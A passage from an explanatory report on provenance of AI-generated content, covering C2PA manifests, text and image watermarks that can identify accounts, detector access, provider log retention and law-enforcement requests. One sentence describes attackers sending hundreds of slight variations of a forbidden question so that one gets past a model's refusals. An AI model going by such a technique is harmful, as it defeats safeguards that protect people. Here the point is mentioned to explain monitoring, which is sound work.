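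The record may also exist where the checker can't reach it. C2PA's interface lets a repository require authorisation, and a company may run a repository only for its own staff. A reader who finds a watermark has to know which company's detector reads it and which store holds the manifest. In August 2026 Indicator found public detectors for only six of thirteen companies, and it fooled all but one of the detectors. Public access has still improved since the Post's test, when OpenAI kept its Sora detector for internal use and Google's SynthID detector was also closed to the public. Rijsbosch and colleagues could use free tools from both companies.

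C2PA has designed a directory to connect separate repositories. It is a shared ledger with no central operator that lists soft bindings alongside the addresses of the repositories that can resolve them. Listing is optional, so unlisted manifests remain hard to find. Young and colleagues consider how best to run manifest stores an open research question and suggest studying both a central collection and a decentralised one. Connecting the stores would also make it easier to trace people through them, which is a reason not to make every manifest searchable by everyone.

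A fingerprint can match the wrong picture. Suppose a safety inspector photographed the same door from the same spot a week earlier, before anyone chained it. The two pictures might have similar fingerprints, and a repository that held only the inspector's record would then return it with a fairly high score. The score measures how similar the pictures are, not the probability that the record belongs to the later one. Attackers can also construct two different images with the same fingerprint. For these reasons, Young and colleagues reserve fingerprints for manual investigation. They add that fingerprints are expensive to store, particularly for video.

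### Which combinations are reliable

Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations, which can be used to rank these outcomes. They assumed favourable conditions, in which a provider generates and signs the media on its own secure servers, adds a watermark, stores a fingerprint and links all three in its databases. Their detailed results fall into five groups.

| What the checker finds | Combinations | Confidence |
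|---|---|---|
| The attached manifest matches the file exactly | 16 | High |
| The attached manifest is missing or doesn't match, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest that matches exactly | 4 | High |
| The watermark leads to a stored manifest that doesn't match exactly | 10 | Low |
| There is no usable manifest or watermark record, but the fingerprint matches an entry | 18 | Lowest |
| None of the three gives a usable result | 12 | No claim possible |

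The numbers count kinds of outcome and don't show how often each occurs. Young and colleagues expect most files to end up with no usable result until C2PA is more common.

The watermark can help a file reach high confidence only if someone removed or replaced the manifest and left the rest of the hashed data unchanged. Recompression, screenshots and crops like the newsroom's all change that data, so those copies fall into the low-confidence group even if the watermark is readable and leads to the right manifest. In the most common cases of accidental loss, then, recovery can suggest a likely manifest but can't verify that it matches the file.

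In six of the 18 fingerprint results, the stored manifest's hash matches the file. Young and colleagues still rate these six as only possible matches and ask for a person to review them. That seems too cautious, since an exact cryptographic match identifies the file however the checker found the manifest. The caution is easier to justify for the other twelve.

Young and colleagues differ from C2PA on what the public should see. In one of C2PA's examples, a woman uses an AI tool to make a picture of a flooded monument, and a malicious user posts a screenshot of it as news. A reader's browser finds the watermark, fetches the manifest and marks the picture as AI-generated. Young and colleagues would class that result as low confidence. They recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results, because people may trust lower-confidence ones too much, and they would give investigators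 access to the rest.

If tools hide every low-confidence result, readers on platforms that strip manifests will see no record, which is the situation soft bindings are meant to address. If tools show a recovered record as though it were attached to the file, a copied watermark can make a genuine photograph look synthetic. Young and colleagues allow a compromise in which a tool displays weaker results only if it clearly separates them from strong ones. For the factory picture, a tool could show the recovered preview beside the copy and state that the two files are not identical. A reader who had found the forger's version would then see that the injured worker is missing from the earlier picture.

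### What a missing record means

Because so many ordinary steps delete the record, its absence is very weak evidence of forgery. The strength of that evidence is the probability that a forged picture reaches the reader without a manifest, divided by the probability that a genuine one does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that no forged picture arrives with a trusted manifest and one genuine picture in ten does. The ratio is then 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1. A reader who thought a picture equally likely to be real or forged would raise the probability of forgery only from 50% to about 53% on finding no manifest. On a platform that deletes every manifest, both probabilities are 1 and the reader learns nothing from a missing one.

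If 95% of genuine photographs kept their records, the ratio would be 1 / 0.05, or 20, and a missing manifest would count heavily against a picture. Young and colleagues expect people to become more sceptical of unsigned content as signed content spreads. They single out people who record human rights abuses and may have no access to signing tools. Others, like the factory employee, may have reason to remove the record before sharing. Genuine pictures from both groups would make up much of the remaining 5%, so the average ratio would be most misleading for the pictures whose authenticity matters most.

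The absence of an AI label is not good evidence that a picture is real. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research in which labelling some AI content increased belief in misleading AI content that had no label. Two-thirds of the deepfakes in their risk-related sample had no platform label, so viewers who treat unlabelled posts as genuine will often be wrong.

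## Watermarks that show which account made the content

A watermark used to recover a lost manifest has to carry an identifier, and that identifier can just as easily refer to an account. Whether a watermark exposes the user depends on how the provider sets up its keys and messages, which nobody can tell by looking at the content. Text is the clearest example because its watermark consists only of word choices.

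### How a key leaves a pattern in text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. *How Claude’s text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and", after which "overcast" and "grey" are both likely and it hardly matters which one the model picks. A text watermark hides its pattern in choices like this.

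Much of the research builds on KGW, a method that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues published in 2023. In outline, following Adobe's explanation, it works like this:

1. Before each token, the program combines a secret key with the preceding text and uses the result to start a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. A different preceding text gives a different split.
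3. The program slightly raises the scores of the green tokens, and the model then picks a token as usual.
4. To check a text, someone with the key rebuilds the split at every position and counts the green tokens.

Let T be the number of tokens, γ the share of the vocabulary that is green and G the number of green tokens in the text. Unmarked text should contain about γT of them. The detector measures how far the count exceeds that, in standard deviations:

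z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens has about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7. A text with 130 green tokens has a z-score of 4.2, which fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would reach.

A text carries more of the pattern when the model has more freedom to choose each token. A common research setting adds 2 to the scores of green tokens. If the model's probability is evenly divided between green and red tokens, this raises the green share to 88%. If one red token has 99.9% of the probability, the green share stays below 1%. Anthropic's example of the second case is the word after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", which has to be "Mathematica". Factual passages and computer code therefore carry a weaker mark than ordinary prose.

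KGW makes some words more likely than they would otherwise be. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, can avoid this. PPC Land describes it as a tournament in which keyed functions score several candidate tokens in each round, and the winner becomes the next token. In a test on nearly 20 million live responses from Google's Gemini, users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally. Anthropic, which uses a version of SynthID-Text, compares it to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi in place of a die. The moves are as random to the players as before, but someone who knows pi can later work out that the game probably followed it.

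Text length affects detection with every method. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's figures for its own text watermark, textGrain. At a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones. It found the mark much less often in mathematical passages.

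If a provider uses one key for all its customers, any of these watermarks is zero-bit. It can show that the provider's model was probably involved, but not which account was used, because every customer's text carries the same kind of pattern.

### An account number hidden in the words

A multi-bit watermark makes the pattern depend on a message as well as on the key. Thirty bits are enough to number a billion accounts, since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. *SAEMark* (2025) summarises a scheme by Qu and colleagues that encodes the message with green lists. The provider splits the account number into segments, and the key assigns each token in the text to one segment. The value of that segment helps decide which tokens are green. To read the number, the provider tries every possible value of each segment and keeps the one that yields the most green tokens.

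The text has to contain enough evidence to recover every part of the number. Suppose the 30 bits form ten segments of three bits each. A text of 200 tokens then has about 20 tokens per segment, from which the reader has to identify one of eight values. *HiMark* (2026) gives this limited evidence as a main reason why extraction is unreliable, and also notes that text quality falls when a provider strengthens the signal to compensate. Even a reader that gets each bit right 99% of the time recovers all 30 correctly in only 74% of texts.

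Error-correcting codes, which add redundancy so that a message survives a few wrong bits, have quickly improved these watermarks. *WeaveMark* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) recovered a 32-bit message from 89.8% of 200-token texts, against 20.8% for the earlier BiMark. With 10% of the tokens replaced, it still recovered a shorter 16-bit message from 86.0% of the texts, against BiMark's 30.7%. In laboratory tests, a few paragraphs can now hold an account number.

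The effect of misreading a watermark depends on how many account numbers are unused. If a billion accounts each have a 30-bit number, 93% of all possible numbers are taken, so a misread number will almost always point to an innocent customer. With 64-bit numbers, a random error would practically never match an account, so the provider would know that the reading had failed. But a 64-bit number needs more text or a stronger signal.

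People who design these schemes recognise the danger. *QuantileMark* (2026) defends tracing by arguing that it holds people who spread disinformation to account, that the mark matters only if the user publishes the text, and that only the provider can connect the number to a person. The last two points do little to protect whistleblowers, because they need to publish, and anyone who can compel the provider can find out who they are. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025) is more cautious and recommends anonymising or encrypting the embedded messages, telling users about them, and never relying on a detected mark as the only evidence in high-stakes cases.

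### A separate key for each account

A provider can also trace accounts with a zero-bit watermark, which encodes no number, by giving each account its own key. To find the account that made a text, the provider runs the detector once with each key and looks for the one that matches.

Checking a text against every account's key turns one test into many, and the false positives add up. At a false-positive rate of 1% per key, a search over a million keys yields about 10,000 false matches for a single text. Choosing the account with the highest score helps if the text is marked, because the right key will often score well above the others. But if a person wrote the text without AI, the highest score belongs to an innocent customer and easily passes a 1% threshold.

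The table shows the threshold needed to keep the chance of a false match at 1% across the whole search. The text lengths are rough estimates for a KGW-type mark that makes 65% of the tokens green instead of 50%. At the length shown, about half of the marked texts would pass the threshold.

| Keys searched | False matches expected at 1% per key | Rate per key needed | Length of text |
|---|---|---|---|
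| 1 | 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 60 tokens |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 200 tokens |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 350 tokens |
| 1 billion | 10 million | 1 in 100 billion | 500 tokens |

False matches are not a fundamental obstacle for longer texts, but they rule out searching a large service with the 1% threshold researchers usually report. A search of that size also takes a million detector runs per text.

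Searching a small group produces fewer false matches. If investigators already know that one of six people on the night shift photographed the chained fire door, they need to test only six keys, and even the loose 1% threshold gives a false match in about one in 17 searches. Per-account keys are least reliable for searching a whole population, so they are most dangerous to people whose anonymity set is already small.

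### What an observer can learn from many outputs

Most research on watermark security deals with people who remove or forge a mark. Aremu, Zhang and Lukas (2026), in *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive*, ask what someone can learn by reading the marks in many outputs from the same account. They distinguish internal from external observers. An internal observer, such as the provider or an authority or platform it has given access, can run the detector and has the list that connects keys to accounts. An external observer has neither and learns from material whose source is public, such as posts under a company's name.

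The experiments covered twelve zero-bit watermarking methods, nine for text using Qwen2.5-14B and three for images using Stable Diffusion v2.1. Up to 16 simulated accounts each had their own key. All the accounts used the same prompts, so that differences in topic couldn't reveal which account made the content, and the training and test data shared no prompts.

For the internal observer, Aremu and colleagues ran every key's detector on each output and chose the account with the highest score. They accepted the match only if the score passed that key's threshold, set to give 1% false positives. Outputs matched to the wrong account or to no account counted as failures. With 16 accounts, every method attributed at least 96% of the outputs correctly. In a small group, a watermark can therefore identify accounts with few errors even if it contains no identity.

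Aremu and colleagues point out that their 1% false-positive rate applies to each key, not to the whole search. If errors were independent across 16 keys, unmarked text would match at least one key about 15% of the time. The 96% figure can't be extended to a service with millions of customers.

The external observer had a harder task, which Aremu and colleagues tested only for KGW text and the Tree-Ring image method. They trained a classifier on 100 to 4,000 outputs per account, labeled by source, and then used it to identify the source of 100 new outputs per account.

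| Test with 16 accounts | KGW text | Tree-Ring images |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| Outsider with 4,000 labelled outputs per account | 73.0% | 91.0% |
| Outsider, no watermark or one key for all | Near chance | Near chance |
| Key holder | At least 96% | At least 96% |

With the smallest training set, the outsider identified only 11.3% of the texts, so success depends heavily on having many examples. In the control tests, the classifier could no longer tell the accounts apart when the outputs had no watermark or when all accounts used the same key. It must therefore have relied on differences between the keys, not on the subject or style of the texts.

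The settings probably made this easier. In the KGW test the green list depended only on the previous token, so each key always favoured the same pairs of words, which a classifier can learn. The Tree-Ring accounts differed in the pattern's radius, shape and colour channel as well as in their random seeds. Aremu and colleagues say the image result therefore doesn't show what would happen if only the seeds differed.

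They also trained a classifier to recognise one chosen account among the 16. It found all 100 of the target's texts, but wrongly attributed 48 of the other 1,500 to the target, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. At these rates, if the target wrote 100 of the 100,000 texts that an observer collected, the classifier would flag all 100 and about 3,200 by other people, so only 3% of the flagged texts would be the target's. Such a tool could help someone draw up a list of suspects, but it couldn't prove authorship.

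Few people have published enough to be at risk from outsiders in this way. Someone who posted one labelled text a day would need about eleven years to reach 4,000, though a busy news site or a company that publishes AI-written product descriptions could do so in weeks. Aremu and colleagues don't claim that such collections exist for typical users, and they didn't test larger groups, paraphrased text or edited images. An outsider would also need the account to keep the same key throughout. They showed that such tracing is possible but found no case of actual surveillance.

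Their argument about internal observers needs fewer assumptions. Suppose a provider gives an authority the detector and the key list for one investigation. If the authority keeps both and the keys don't change, it can keep identifying which account on the list produced any new text it finds from those accounts. In the factory case, it could link the picture of the door to anything else the employee made with the same tool, including pictures posted on other sites.

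One reply is that watermarks add nothing because providers already log every request. Aremu and colleagues answer that a watermark, unlike a log, travels with the content. This matters for outputs that surface elsewhere, although a provider that stores copies of its outputs could also search those copies. Another reply is that watermarks are meant for attribution. Aremu and colleagues accept this for a single authorised investigation but object to unlimited repetition.

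Aremu and colleagues propose three ways to limit the risk: keys shared by groups of accounts, regular replacement of keys, and restricted access to detectors and key lists. They tested none directly, though their shared-key control suggests that sharing keys would protect accounts within a group. Shared keys also make it harder to find an abuser, and the smaller the group, the more the mark reveals. Replacing keys helps only if the observer can't connect an account's old key to its new one.

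### The argument for marking every user's pictures

In *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms*, Guan, Arosemena and colleagues (2026) propose that generators embed the user's identity in each picture. They argue that a caption can make a harmless picture harmful, as when someone generates an ordinary street scene and posts it with the words "I know your address". A filter that examines only the picture finds nothing wrong, and the person behind the post may have deleted the account by the time anyone investigates. Metadata is easy to remove, and a provider's logs may be sparse or stored in another country. Some abusers might be deterred if they knew that each picture could be traced to them.

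Their system, STAMP-V, works in five steps:

1. The generator turns a user's identifier into a short message and signs it with a secret key.
2. It hides the signature, or a 32-bit code computed from it, in the picture. Hiding a message so that nobody notices it is called steganography.
3. When someone posts the picture, a classifier judges the picture and its caption together.
4. If the classifier finds the combination harmful, the system extracts the hidden identifier and checks it.
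5. Investigators match the identifier to a person. If necessary, and with authorisation, they compare usernames, activity patterns and browser cookies across platforms.

Guan and colleagues tried five ways of hiding the identifier in about 1,100 images. Three methods stored the full signature bit by bit, and none of those signatures survived strong JPEG compression, which platforms often apply. The other two spread the 32-bit code as faint noise over the whole picture. One survived compression in 96.8% of images and the other in 77.4%. Both survived slight blurring and resizing in about 98%. The classifier ranked harmful pairs above harmless ones almost perfectly (AUC of 0.99 out of 1).

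The robustness figures need some caution because the paper's text and results table conflict. According to the text, the three bit-by-bit methods failed completely after blurring, but the table lists success rates of 71% to 100% for the same test.

A larger problem is that a recovered code may not identify a single user. In the two robust methods, the detector compares the recovered code with the one it expects and accepts a close match. After blurring, one method got between 3% and 22% of the bits wrong, or one to seven of the 32. About one random 32-bit code in a thousand lies within seven bits of any given code. In the worst case, around a thousand innocent people in a service with a million users would therefore match as well as the real one. The experiments show that the mark survives, but not that it can identify one account among many. Guan and colleagues also left the fifth step untested.

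Every picture already contains the identifier, so the classifier protects ordinary users only if whoever has the decoder follows the rule and runs it just on posts flagged as harmful. Even if the rule were followed, mistakes could expose many people. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless posts, a platform with a million such posts a day would decode 10,000 identities a day without good reason. A filter could misjudge an angry post like the employee's picture of the door, with its caption accusing the managers of endangering lives.

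Guan and colleagues note that logs miss people who run open-source tools at home, but their own system would miss them too.

### What deployed watermarks reveal

The large providers describe marks that reveal much less. Anthropic says that its text watermark carries no identifying information and that nobody can trace it to a person, organisation or chat. The detector estimates the likelihood that Anthropic's model Claude helped write a text, but can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. Anthropic introduced the mark to comply with EU law but applies it worldwide.

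| Mark | What a check reports | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, text | Whether Claude was probably involved | Approved organisations, including regulators, police, media and researchers |
| OpenAI, text | Whether OpenAI's mark is present | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| OpenAI, images and audio | Whether OpenAI's tools produced the file | Anyone |
| Google, images, video and audio | Whether Google's AI made or edited the file | Signed-in users of the Gemini app |

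Anthropic's statement is stronger than OpenAI's and Google's because it covers the watermark itself and its key. OpenAI's covers the detectors. Rijo reports that the text detector doesn't identify users or reveal their prompts, and OpenAI's help page says that the public tool for images and audio "does not identify who created the content". Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* likewise describes what the check finds. A detector that reports only yes or no could be reading a mark that contains more, so a promise about the detector's output doesn't limit what the mark contains.

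SynthID also shows that a provider's mark can identify a group of users. OpenAI's images carry Google's SynthID, and the public tool that OpenAI introduced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) checks for OpenAI's marks. The two companies' marks must therefore differ in either the key or the message. The same technique could distinguish smaller groups. At present, each group is a company's entire customer base, so the mark reveals very little about any one customer.

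Outsiders can only partly test such promises. They could open several accounts, collect thousands of outputs from each and train a classifier to tell the accounts apart, as Aremu and colleagues did. If the classifier succeeded, the provider would need to explain why. A failure would be less informative, because a mark that leaves word probabilities unchanged may be too subtle for a classifier to learn. An independent audit of the provider's keys would be better evidence.

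Even a zero-bit mark, which is the same for everyone, can narrow the search for a writer. Suppose an anonymous memo about the fire door carries Anthropic's watermark and only nine people at the factory have access to Claude. Anyone with the detector's result and the company's list of users can reduce the anonymity set to nine, provided that the writer used a work account. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that some businesses can use the detector to check their own Claude outputs, so rules about who can use the detector matter for zero-bit marks too.

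### Limiting what a detector may check

Rules on how a watermark detection key may be used are normally just promises, since the key works on any text its holder can find. Huang, Raffel and colleagues (2026) build limits into the key itself in *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models*. In their example, a company's compliance team should check published reports for AI use but could run the same detector on employees' private drafts. Someone with a key without such limits could also scan a person's public posts, learn which subjects that person relies on AI for, and use this for blackmail or targeted fraud.

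In one scheme, each output has an attribute, such as its subject, and each detection key has a policy stating which attributes the key covers. A key for medicine detects the mark in medical texts, but its holder cannot distinguish a marked text about economics from an unmarked one.

The provider keeps a master key. After the model drafts an answer, a classifier determines its subject. A constrained pseudorandom function combines the master key and the subject into a secret number, which the model uses as the source of its random choices when it writes the final answer. A detector classifies the text again, computes the same number and looks for its traces in the words. The medical key can compute this number only for medical texts. One master key serves all subjects. If the provider instead used a separate key for every combination of 50 yes-or-no attributes, it would need 2⁵⁰ keys, about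 a million billion.

Huang and colleagues proved that the scheme is secure under standard cryptographic assumptions. They also built a prototype with a small language model and five subjects. The detector found the mark in 86% to 98% of the texts when given the key for the right subject, but it also reported a mark in 14% to 33% when given keys for other subjects. They attribute these wrong detections mainly to the detector's own false positives, not to a leak between subjects. Whatever the cause, a detector that is wrong that often is useless as evidence. Marking also made the model two to three times slower, and the first 100 tokens of every text carried no mark.

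The scheme doesn't prevent misuse within the permitted subject. A hospital with a medical key could use it on an anonymous complaint about patient safety as well as on the reports it is supposed to check. The scheme also doesn't limit the provider, whose master key detects everything. In its present form, it can't restrict a key to particular accounts, because the detector has to infer the attribute from the text alone, and the text doesn't identify the account.

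The type of watermark might protect anonymity more than the policies do. If a watermark is undetectable, nobody without a key can efficiently distinguish marked from unmarked outputs, even after asking the model for many of them. If two accounts had separate keys, an outsider couldn't tell their texts apart by the mark, because both would look unmarked. Aremu and colleagues expect such watermarks to weaken outside identification but haven't tested this. Internal observers could still identify accounts just as well, because they have the keys.

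## Provider and platform logs, and how a trace reaches a person

A provider can match an account number hidden in a watermark to an account, but that account may contain only an email address. Other companies usually hold the records that connect the address to a person, so a trace requires a series of separate requests, any of which can fail.

### From a file to a name

Suppose the police want to identify someone who added the injured worker to the factory picture with a hosted tool and posted the result. This person is easier to catch than the forger who works at home.

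| Step | Who holds the data | What opens it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the tool | The provider that runs the detector | Nothing, if the detector is public | The mark is gone or never existed |
| Find the account | The provider, or a company that resells its model | The provider's own search, or a request that already identifies the account | The provider has deleted the record, or the user never signed in |
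| Get the account details | The provider | In the US, a subpoena | False name, throwaway email address |
| Check payment, phone and network data | Card issuer, phone company, internet provider | A separate legal demand to each | Prepaid card, borrowed connection |
| Connect the account to a person | The suspect, on a phone or computer | Usually a search warrant | Shared or stolen account |

The first step is the easiest because providers who sign the EU Code must give law enforcement free, unlimited use of their detectors. They must also let users download a signed result with a hash of the file and the time of the check, which could help show a court what the detector found.

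The second step is often the hardest. OpenAI's (2026) policy on government requests requires each request to "unambiguously identify" the account and give the period it covers. A picture alone does neither, unless OpenAI agrees to search its own records first. For civil lawsuits, OpenAI (2026) warns that it may be unable to find an account from a name, network address, postal address or phone number alone, and suggests supplying an email address. So the police may do better to start from the platform, whose log shows which account posted the picture, or from a suspect whose email address they already have. If the forger ran an open model at home, there is no provider log, so the police can use only the platform's.

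This requirement protects someone hidden among millions of users much better than someone on a short list. The factory's managers probably have private email addresses on file for all six people on the night shift, and could list all six accounts in a single civil request. They would still need a subpoena or order that is valid in California, where OpenAI is based. OpenAI may reject a request as too broad. Where the law allows, it also notifies users before disclosing anything, so the employee might have time to object.

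Once the police have identified the account, the legal threshold depends on what they want to see. In the US, OpenAI discloses "non-content" data, including the user's name, email address, payment information and transaction history, in response to a subpoena, which prosecutors can often issue without a judge. It requires a search warrant or an equivalent order for prompts, uploaded files and outputs. Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland have their contract with OpenAI's Irish company, which requires a judge's authorisation before it gives the Irish authorities any user data, so on paper a European user's name has more protection than an American's. Police elsewhere normally have to go through their governments, although OpenAI's US company sometimes accepts foreign orders directly.

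OpenAI may also disclose data without a legal order if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. In the second half of 2025, it received ten emergency requests and disclosed data for one.

Even a correct and complete log identifies only an account. If a whole shift shares one login, the police can't tell from the log who typed the request, and if someone has stolen a password, the log identifies the victim's account. Many apps send their customers' requests to a large provider's model through a programming interface, so the provider's log shows the app company's account, and the police have to serve a second demand on that company, which may be abroad. The model's maker may not hold the data at all. For example, under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), the prompts and outputs of customers who use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud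 stay with that cloud provider.

Google lets people use Gemini without signing in, and according to ConductAtlas' *72-Hour Retention for Signed-Out Users*, Google may keep their conversations for up to 72 hours. Such a log can contain the whole conversation without naming anyone.

### How long the records last

A provider can hand over only the logs it still has. The large providers publish different retention periods for different kinds of use, and the exceptions matter more than the default periods.

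| Service | What the provider keeps | After the user deletes it | Longer retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Saved chats until deletion, temporary chats up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | For security or legal reasons |
| Claude, personal plans | Saved chats until deletion | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years for chats flagged as violations, up to 7 for their safety scores |
| Claude, organisations with a zero-retention contract | Nothing, or 30 days for the strongest models | Not applicable | For flagged or legally required data |
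| Gemini | 18 months by default | The user can delete earlier | Up to 3 years for chats that staff have reviewed, stored apart from the account |

The ChatGPT row is based on OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, and the personal plans row is based on Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. The Gemini default comes from Google's safety pages, and the three-year period comes from a privacy text last updated in March 2025 (Google, 2025).

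Suppose the employee blurred the faces in ChatGPT and deleted the chat on 28 February. OpenAI would normally erase it by 30 March. If the police sent a preservation request on 20 March, OpenAI would keep whatever data it still had for 90 days, until 18 June. A second request would extend this to 16 September. These requests would give the police time to obtain a warrant, but wouldn't let them read the data. If the police waited until April to send the first request, OpenAI would probably have nothing left to preserve.

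Deleting the chat may not be enough, however, because ChatGPT can save files separately from the conversation that used them. The unblurred photograph could stay in the account's file library until the employee deletes it too.

A work account is even riskier. On business plans, the organisation decides how long saved files are kept, and OpenAI provides an interface that lets compliance software retrieve them, so an employer with that access would not need a subpoena.

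### Can a provider search what it made before?

A provider that stores its outputs cannot necessarily match a copy found elsewhere to one of them. OpenAI has said more than most about its ability to do this. Its *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), published in March, describes internal image and audio search tools that can trace a video back to Sora "with high accuracy", but gives no figure. The tools build on earlier systems for ChatGPT's images. Tech Policy Press noted that only OpenAI could use the search and that the public had no equivalent tool for sound.

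OpenAI's description covers only the tool that made the video. The company didn't say what it stores with each fingerprint, which determines whether a match also returns the account. Many Sora videos had a visible moving watermark that included the creator's name, so anyone who saw one could learn who made it without the search or a subpoena.

OpenAI closed the Sora app on 26 April 2026 and scheduled the programming interface to close on 24 September. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the company will permanently delete users' Sora data after any final export period. The notice doesn't mention the search index. If OpenAI kept the index's fingerprints but deleted the account data, it could still recognise an old clip as Sora's but not identify whose it was. A clip from 2025 that resurfaces in an election campaign next year may therefore be impossible to trace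 through OpenAI to the person who made it.

Providers also search their logs for patterns of behaviour. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its strongest models, which it calls Mythos-class, for 30 days, even for organisations whose contracts otherwise promise zero retention. It argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question in the hope that one gets through. Such searches start from suspicious accounts rather than from a file found elsewhere, and most of the documented cases below began similarly.

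### What the law requires providers to log and disclose

The EU, China and India take three different positions on who should keep a log and who may see it.

Under the EU Code, providers may log outputs only, or use fingerprinting, to supplement the marks in a file but not to replace them. The Code suggests direct logging for text and fingerprinting for sound and pictures. A provider that chooses either must let users control what is logged, who can see the log and how long it is kept, and must delete entries once they have served their purpose. The measure does not commit providers to keeping prompts. Detectors must also delete a file after checking it, so that a journalist who tests a leaked picture does not add it to a new archive.

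These limits apply only to logs kept to recognise AI content. A log of outputs alone could confirm that the blurring tool produced the factory picture without recording who asked for it. But the same company may also keep the employee's chat history as part of the service. That history reveals more because it is linked to the employee's account, and the Code's logging measure doesn't cover it.

China requires providers to log who receives AI content without a visible or audible label. Under the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since September 2025, AI content that could mislead people normally has to carry such a label. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, Article 9 lets a user request a version without this label if the service agreement makes the user responsible for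 labelling it, and the provider must then keep a log of the recipient's information for at least six months. Article 12 also obliges providers to support action against related crimes. Whereas China sets a minimum retention period, the EU Code pushes providers that keep logs to delete them early.

India's rules on synthetic content, in force since 20 February 2026, apply to intermediaries, including social media platforms. If a user breaks the rules, the consequences can include removal of the post, suspension of the account and, "in accordance with applicable law", disclosure of the user's identity to a complainant who is a victim or acts on a victim's behalf. The summary *Regulating Artificially Generated Media* quotes the rule as stating that a violation "may lead to" these steps. The law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas reads them as part of the action a platform must take when it finds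 a violation, even if nobody has complained. It is therefore unclear how much choice a platform has.

The argument for the Indian rule is that it helps people whom the police may ignore. A woman whose neighbour posts a fake nude of her needs to know who did it before she can seek a court order or compensation, and a criminal investigation may never start. WITNESS's *India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* doesn't dispute that such harm is serious, but objects that the platform need not warn the user, the user has no procedure for contesting the identification, and the rule sets no standard for checking whether the complainant is really a victim. WITNESS wants a judge to authorise every disclosure. The disclosure provision was also absent from the draft the government put out for consultation.

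The rule's effect depends on how Indian courts read "in accordance with applicable law". If they take it to require a court order, the rule adds little to what a victim could already request. Otherwise, a platform's own staff decide. In the factory case, a manager could complain that the picture of the chained door was fabricated with AI and defamed him. The platform would have to judge whether the employee had broken the rules, perhaps using detection software that correctly flags the picture as altered by AI.

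### The case for tracing

A label on a fake nude of a real person shows viewers that it is fake, but it doesn't stop the maker from producing another or identify anyone the victim could sue. Banning, prosecuting or suing someone requires identifying at least their account and usually their name. This is the strongest reason for keeping logs, especially when a file does harm even if everyone knows it is synthetic, as with sexual images of children.

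WPXI's *Pennsylvania man accused of creating AI-generated child pornography faces federal charges* (2026) describes a case in which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives American companies' reports of child abuse material, flagged an account on Grok, xAI's chatbot. Investigators examined the accused man's phone and found the Grok app logged into that account, along with several generated files that depicted minors. They linked the account to him through the NCMEC report and his phone, without relying on a watermark or a manifest.

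Tech Times UK's *Washington Man Allegedly Used AI to Turn Hundreds of Children's Public Photos* (2026) reported that in September 2026 federal prosecutors accused a 23-year-old Washington man of using an app to alter hundreds of photographs, including pictures of minors. In this case the altered pictures were on his phone, so the police didn't need a mark in the files to link them to him. Both cases had only reached the charging stage, and a court may reject the charges.

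In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that "likely originated in China" and had produced social media content, including political cartoons, for a covert operation. PC Gamer, which reported the ban, thought the operation had achieved basically nothing. Only OpenAI's own records could show what those accounts had generated. The records led to a probable country rather than a person, but that was enough for a ban.

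OpenAI tells the authorities about its users far more often than the authorities ask. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for the first half of 2026, against 794 government requests for user data. According to OpenAI, these reports may contain information about the user as well as the material itself, and NCMEC reviews them before passing them to the police. The number of reports is not the number of offenders, since OpenAI may file several about one person. The reports also cover all child abuse material and endangerment found on its services, not only what its models generated.

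These cases support keeping logs much better than they support hiding identifiers in every file. In each, investigators or the company started with an account or a device. Guan and colleagues designed their embedded identifier for a harder task, tracing an anonymous picture back to its maker, and none of these cases involved that. A mark that names only the tool could still help, because the police would know which company to approach. The company's log could supply the account, and a judge could decide whether the police may see it. Together, the mark and the log would give investigators most of what an embedded account number offers, provided that the company still has its past outputs and can search them.

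### The case against keeping logs

Governments request logs because providers keep them, and they are doing so more often. The table shows the government requests OpenAI reported for the second half of 2024 and for the two most recent periods.

| Government requests received by OpenAI | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content data | 57 | 224 | 620 |
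| Content | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |

The total rose about elevenfold in eighteen months, from 71 to 794. User growth probably explains part of this, and the counts are tiny compared with the number of people who use ChatGPT. OpenAI doesn't break the requests down by offence, so it's unclear how many concerned a generated picture and how many concerned an ordinary crime that a suspect had discussed with a chatbot. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data for 146 of the 224 non-content requests and 62 of the 75 content requests. These figures exclude American national security demands, because the law allows companies to publish those only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported 0–249 for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic reported 0–99 for 2024.

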